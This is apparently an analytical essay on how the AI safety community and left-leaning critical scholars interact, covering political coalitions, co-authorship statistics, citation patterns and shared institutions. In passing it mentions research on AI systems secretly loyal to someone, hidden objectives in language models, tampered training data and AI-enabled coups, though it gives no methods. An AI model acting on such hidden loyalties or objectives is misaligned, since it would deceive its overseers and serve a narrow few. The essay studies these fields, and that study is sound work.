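In the World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), Joseph Kishore objected to the people Sanders associated with and accused him and the union leaders of "politically legitimizing the fascist right". Another speaker, Amy Kremer, leads Humans First, whose predecessor organised the Washington rally held before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Blackburn had pledged to deport immigrants "whether it takes planes, trains or starships".

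Kishore also found it absurd to denounce oligarchs at an event run by the Future of Life Institute, which oligarchs had funded. The institute received $10 million from Elon Musk early on and about $665 million in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In 2022 it offered $100,000 to the foundation of Nya Dagbladet, a Swedish publication known for conspiracy theories about Jews, but withdrew the offer before paying anything.

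The money is a reason to watch the institute closely, but it has not stopped the institute from seeking a ban that would apply to Musk's own AI business. The objection to Bannon is harder to answer. Appearing with him may win Sanders some Republican votes, but immigrants and others whom Bannon's movement targets would be harmed if the appearance makes Bannon more respectable. Kishore's site is Trotskyist and was never likely to join a coalition led by Sanders, but readers who like Sanders can share the objection. Whether the appearance was worth it depends largely on how Republicans vote in the future.

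Others object to talk of extinction. Brian Merchant saw some tactical value in it, but also thought it helped OpenAI and Anthropic. Some liberals who dislike the industry are doubtful too. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, sees widespread and multiplying problems from AI, none of which "involves a digital demon that kills us all".

### Objections in the safety community

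Safety advocates have two fears about the left. One is that Republicans will turn against AI safety because socialists favour it. In *The current AI strategic landscape*, a post on the effective altruism forum, a veteran of campaigns on inequality and emissions warns that if AI becomes a left-right issue "we’re in a lot of trouble". The writer remembers how slowly the climate movement advanced when companies and governments jointly opposed it, and doubts there is time to go through that again.

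In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) replies that a popular cause makes the politician who adopts it look better, and the cause does not suffer. When Sanders came out against Flock's surveillance cameras, many right-wingers shared his post, saying they disliked him but agreed. Trump also backed down on tariffs and the occupation of Minneapolis under intensely partisan criticism, because both policies were unpopular.

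In both Trump examples, a president retreated from something voters disliked, which is easier than creating a regulator with power over a rich industry. Climate policy is a closer comparison. Most Americans have long told pollsters they support limits on carbon dioxide, but the parties divided over them and Congress never passed a general limit. Popularity may keep AI safety from becoming a partisan insult but still not be enough to pass a law.

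The other fear is that the allies' concerns will crowd out concern about extinction. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that a movement trying to address everyone's worries could become an "omnicause" and lose sight of the worry that ought to be central. Leicht gives an example in *The flood*. A federal draft associated with Representative Lori Trahan offered what he considers real gains in safety, but would also have overridden many state laws on AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading safety group, ran advertisements against Trahan that focused on the loss of state laws and didn't mention the gains.

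Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place but sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Leicht could call that a bad deal. But the state laws at stake include California's 2025 law on catastrophic risk, so even a campaigner who cared only about extinction had a reason to defend them. The advertisements are better evidence that safety groups now choose arguments voters respond to than that these groups have forgotten their own concerns.

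### The scholars who stayed away

Reports of the Pro-Human Assembly, hosted by the physicist Max Tegmark, name senators, union presidents and a former Anthropic researcher, but no left critical scholars. Gage's guide treats AI ethics as a faction separate from both AI safety and the populists. The AI ethics faction was not among the three that spent substantial money on the midterms.

The clearest case of a critical research institute and safety groups acting together is a spring 2026 letter asking Congress to protect workers from employers' use of AI. The AFL-CIO and the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, helped lead the 40 organisations that sent it. The signatories included Data & Society, a New York institute that studies the social effects of technology, and the safety groups Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Future of Life Institute added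 its name after the letter had gone to Congress, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The safety groups supported the left's demands about discrimination and workers' rights, and Data & Society did not have to endorse any claim about extinction.

The scholars' absence may have affected the superintelligence bill. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson had asked on whose terms AI would be made safe, and Marxist scholars wanted the public to have the power to refuse a system. Sanders's office says the new department would take its independent advice from a board of "experts on artificial intelligence". It mentions no seats for workers or the people the systems affect, although Sanders has demanded seats for workers on the boards of private corporations.

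## Has the exchange changed what researchers work on?

Scholars can change what other researchers study without joining a political coalition. Evidence of such influence would include a safety researcher or critic acknowledging a debt to the other side, citing its work for an idea, writing a paper with one of its members, or helping to build or fund an institution that both sides use. Finding that both sides now write about the same subjects would be weaker evidence, because they could have reached those subjects separately. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that scientists often make the same discovery independently, and everyone who studies AI has watched the same few companies grow.

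### Who writes with whom

Joint papers are the easiest of these to count. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 terms typical of safety research, such as "power-seeking", and 102 typical of ethics research, such as "racial bias". They then used a language model to discard papers mainly about other topics, which left 6,442. Each paper's score is the share of its matching terms that come from the safety list, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75. An author's score combines the scores of their papers.

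Among the 4,564 people with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between members of the same camp. If two camps of equal size mixed freely, the figure would be about 50 per cent. A few people also account for most of the links between the camps. When Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers, the best-connected 1 per cent of authors appeared in 58 per cent of them.

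Of the 4,564 people, 2,328 had used terms from both lists, so the two groups are less separate than the first figure suggests. Someone who has published only pure safety papers can't have written one with someone who has published only pure ethics papers, because the joint paper would have to be purely about safety and purely about ethics. Every link between the camps therefore involves at least one person who has worked on both subjects.

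Roytburg and Miller must have put people who work on both safety and ethics into one camp or the other, because their percentages leave no room for a third group. In their study, safety researchers had 73.5 per cent of their links inside safety, and ethics researchers had 68.2 per cent of theirs inside ethics. For each link between the camps, there were therefore about 2.77 links inside safety and 2.14 inside ethics, so 4.91 of every 5.91 links, or 83.1 per cent, were within a camp. Roytburg and Miller describe the people in their camps as "exclusively" focused on safety or ethics, but many of them only lean towards one.

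The dependence on a few connectors is also less striking than it looks, because researchers in most fields rely on a few prolific colleagues to connect them. When the two researchers shuffled the camp labels at random without changing the network, the top 1 per cent still appeared on 52.9 per cent of the chains. Distance is clearer evidence of separation, since a chain of five steps or fewer connects 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, against 21.5 per cent with shuffled labels. But such a chain connects only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics, compared with 23.6 per cent within safety. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. Safety looks like a fairly close community, and ethics more like a loose collection of people who study different harms.

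Roytburg and Miller did not compare the two camps with other pairs of neighbouring fields, such as labour economics and the sociology of work, so their study does not show whether 83.1 per cent is unusual. Co-authorship data also miss researchers who change what they work on after reading the other camp's papers but do not collaborate with anyone in it.

### Four ways to treat another field

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines the content of ethics and safety papers. Kasirzadeh is the philosopher who proposed the accumulative hypothesis. The ethics set contains all 1,775 papers from the field's two main conferences since 2018. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

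GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measures how directly the paper discusses the other field, and integration measures how far it brings the two fields' concerns into one framework. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high. A paper that only cites the other field in its introduction has low engagement. The combinations of high and low scores give four modes, which the table shows for the 3,536 papers with full text online.

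| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4 per cent of the papers, though the name is misleading. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper falls into this category simply by not discussing the other field. The figure mostly reflects specialisation, since an engineer who has found a better way to detect tampered training data has little reason to mention hiring software. About 40 per cent of safety papers and 25 per cent of ethics papers refer to the other field at least once, usually in passing.

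The counts for the three rare modes are uncertain too. The researchers scored 272 papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they differed from the model, they read its explanations and sometimes changed their own scores. This raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62, but the second comparison was no longer independent. They had also checked every paper that the model first put in a rare mode, but only 100 of the others. If the model had wrongly classed one in a hundred of the others as disengaged, it would have missed about 34 rare-mode papers, more than half the number of bridging papers it found. A sample of 100 would have a better than one in three chance of including none of them.

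The difference between the fields is large enough to hold despite some errors. Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from ethics. This supports Häggström's impression that most academic hostility comes from that field, although fewer than 2 per cent of ethics papers were hostile. Safety papers were more likely to coexist with the other field or bridge the two. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest, however, that the coexisting safety papers may reflect recent calls for a sociotechnical approach without drawing deeply on the concerns of AI ethics.

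The two fields meet most directly over value alignment. Reward models, the programs that turn raters' choices into scores, are a subject of 25 per cent of bridging papers and 38 per cent of confrontational ones, compared with 10 per cent of disengaged papers. Moral reasoning in AI shows a similar pattern. Researchers who bridge the fields use a technique from safety to study a question from ethics, such as whose values a system should follow. Those who confront the other field doubt that anyone can combine contested values into a single target. This overlap is the best sign in either study that technical researchers have taken up the critics' question. But the question has not spread far, since none of the 91 bridging and confrontational papers deals with making models robust against attack, a subject of one in five disengaged papers.

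More surprisingly, 13 of the 38 safety papers that bridge the fields discuss whether public overseers have the knowledge and legal power they need, for example to set reporting standards for audits without the audited firms' involvement. Only one of the 21 bridging papers from ethics does so. The numbers are small, but some safety researchers have evidently taken up the question of public control over AI companies, which left critics accuse the safety field of ignoring.

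### Where neither study looks

Conference papers on AI ethics represent left scholarship poorly. *Inhuman Power* is a book, the TESCREAL article appeared in an online journal and the quarrel of September 2026 took place largely in magazines, so neither collection includes them. Bristow and colleagues note that AI ethics grew partly out of critical theory and science and technology studies, but also out of machine ethics and technical work on algorithmic bias. Both studies would count a computer scientist who removes gender bias from a translation program as an ethicist, though that person may not object to capitalism.

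The collections also cover safety research thinly. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, and neither study covers LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where safety researchers try out many of their ideas first. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left "sociotechnical AI safety" out of their two categories because they found it unclear what the term means in practice. That is understandable, but it means their study doesn't measure the part of safety research that critics are most likely to have influenced.

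Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, most of them found through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They asked about research with human participants, such as interviews, experiments and fieldwork. The study was not about the left, but it is relevant because social scientists have long urged AI researchers to study the people AI systems affect.

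Technical researchers rated research with people as less useful than sociotechnical researchers did, and they collaborated least across disciplines. Yet respondents in every discipline did less research with people than the value they placed on it would suggest. The obstacles were mostly practical. On a scale from 0 to 4, lack of time scored 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, while doubts about the research's usefulness or robustness scored 1.2. One technical researcher lost a grant and had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000. Another interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000.

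Supervisors and reputation also affect what researchers work on. A doctoral student whose adviser cared only about benchmarks planned to "shoehorn in" social questions while keeping the thesis looking like ordinary AI research. A theorist avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would say she was there only because she was a woman. A critic's argument could therefore persuade many researchers without changing their research.

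The survey also found more agreement than the public quarrel would suggest. Technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers rated the severity of several risks similarly, including human extinction. People who attend a conference meant for both fields are probably more open to each other than most, so this is weak evidence about those who stay away.

### What the papers on power cite

Any influence of left scholarship on the safety community should show in the community's recent work on concentrated power, which warns that owners and rulers may stop needing other people. In their paper on gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues cite 70 works, none of them by Marx, Kate Crawford, Meredith Whittaker, Timnit Gebru or the AI Now Institute. They credit earlier versions of their idea to Bostrom, Scott Alexander, the safety researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, and Kasirzadeh.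 The people they thank include Carl Shulman and Owen Cotton-Barratt, both long active in effective altruism.

Their list does contain some links to the other side. They discuss Leggett's 2021 paper "Feeding the beast", which argues that corporate capitalism already works against human flourishing and calls corporations "machines that enforce a singleness of purpose". Leggett's paper came out at one of the two ethics conferences that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied. The comparison between capitalism and misaligned AI therefore now appears in a leading safety paper, with its source cited.

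Kulveit and colleagues also cite a 2015 article by Allan Dafoe in Science, Technology, & Human Values, a leading STS journal. Many STS scholars reject the idea that technology drives history. Dafoe argued that it contains some truth, because military and economic competition can force societies to adopt a technology even when each person is free to refuse it. He later founded the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford. In citing this STS article, Kulveit and colleagues were therefore citing a member of the safety community who disputed the field's usual view.

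Other influences may not appear in a list of references. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologists Anthony Giddens and Charles Tilly, who both critiqued Marx's ideas at length. A reader can absorb part of a Marxist argument from such writers without reading *Capital*.

*AI-enabled coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, mostly cites safety researchers and scholars of coups and failing democracies. It also cites an article by the anthropologist Jason Hickel and two colleagues on unequal exchange, which is about how rich countries gain from badly paid labour elsewhere. The paper uses the article only in a footnote, for an estimate that about half of the world's GDP pays for human labour. A citation count would include this as a link to left scholarship, but the paper does not draw on the article's argument.

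Two entries on auditing are more substantial. One is a 2014 proposal by Christian Sandvig and colleagues to test internet platforms for discrimination with a method that social scientists had used on landlords and employers, in which they sent in matched applicants who differed only in, say, race. The other is a 2022 paper by Deborah Raji and colleagues on outside audits of AI. *AI-enabled coups* recommends audits to find out whether an AI system is secretly loyal to somebody, so part of its defence against coups resembles a tool that others developed against discrimination. It draws only partly on this work, because the list also includes safety researchers' own experiments on finding hidden objectives in language models.

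Raji's case also shows that a hostile critic can still have influence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" as an ethics paper that rejects the safety community's framing, because Raji and co-authors argued in it that fears of losing control assume a competence many deployed systems lack. People who ignored that argument could still use Raji's work on audits.

The third of these works, on the intelligence curse, comes from the same circle as the other two. Drago and Laine thank David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, for reviewing drafts, and *AI-enabled coups* lists Drago's essay. The three appeared within four months of each other in 2025, so they should not count as independent discoveries.

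They also share an academic source, research on states that live off oil. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 1987 book on the rentier state in the Arab world; Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar cite a survey of work on the "resource curse"; and Drago and Laine based their title on that phrase. Safety researchers can learn from political scientists, without reading Marx, how rulers behave when they don't need their subjects.

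### Joint institutions and money

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has both fields in its name and held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Roytburg and Miller praise it as an attempt at unification, but note that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Some experts who spoke to Bo and colleagues were disappointed. One governance researcher felt the association still reflected safety more than ethics because "the safety groups have money and presence", and another expert said the opportunities for bridging "didn't quite work this year".

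Shared authorship has gone further in the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, a review of the evidence that governments commissioned after Britain's summit and that Yoshua Bengio chaired. Roytburg and Miller list its contributors, who include Raji, Arvind Narayanan and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who has studied science and inequality. They also complain that the report largely neglects bias and fairness. That is unfair, since it has sections on bias, jobs, market concentration, privacy and the environment, as well as on weapons and loss of control. Critics of the safety community therefore helped write an official account of AI safety that covers their subjects. But the report reviews existing research, so its coverage of a subject does not show that anyone has started a new project on it.

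Google DeepMind employs Iason Gabriel, and Kasirzadeh lists it as an affiliation alongside her university. In 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind noted that methods for reducing toxic speech had biased language models' predictions against marginalised groups. A divided field easily misses this kind of result, because one team tests for toxicity and another for fairness. But these researchers depend on an AI company for pay or access, a kind of dependence Whittaker warned about.

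Bo and colleagues say that safety research broadened in response to its critics, and they cite work on "system safety", which treats accidents as failures of whole organisations. The papers they cite include one by Shalaleh Rismani, who is also their co-author, and one by Roel Dobbe, who helped count how often critical scholars mention Marx and class. So some of the broadening consists of critics publishing their work as safety research. This has changed what the field includes, but it is not evidence that existing safety researchers changed their minds.

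Evidence about funding is scarce. A grant reviewer told Bo and colleagues in an interview of promising movement towards funding sociotechnical work. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute offered up to $4 million for projects to reduce AI-driven concentration of power. The call came before the three works of 2025, so a safety funder already cared about the subject by then. This offer would count as influence from the left only if the institute had taken the idea from left scholars or paid them to pursue it.

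### From safety to its critics

Some scholars outside the safety community have openly borrowed from it. O'Neill and colleagues, the post-growth economists, applied the "alignment problem" to economic growth. Bo and colleagues, who mostly study how people use computers, list gradual disempowerment among the harms people experience from AI, along with emotional dependence and the loss of skills. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticizes the idea of gradual disempowerment in detail and names other academics who have developed gradual scenarios. Within about eighteen months, the idea had readers well beyond the forums, but apart from O'Neill and colleagues' work, little of this comes from the left.

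The larger effect on critical scholars has been to give them something new to study. Gebru and Torres traced the safety community's intellectual origins, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how it recruits, and Bareis and colleagues read 81 articles on existential risk. All of them approached the subject as critics, and they spent months or years on it, though it barely existed for their fields in 2015.

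The two sides probably came to worry about the concentration of power independently. Each had its own sources before they began to quarrel in earnest. Left critical scholars had Marx, who in 1867 described machines that broke strikes. The AI safety community had Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that competition might slowly erode what people value, and Alexander, who in 2016 imagined an economy without humans. Both sides had more reason to worry once a few companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI.

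The examples also suggest that the safety writers did not take the idea from Marx. People who borrow an idea tend to borrow its examples too, but the safety writers use oil states and English landowners, while the left writes about strikes and the machines used to defeat them. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has yet seen a society that can do without people's work. James Nasmyth's engineers had seen something like it in their own trade, and anyone drawing on Marx would probably have mentioned them.
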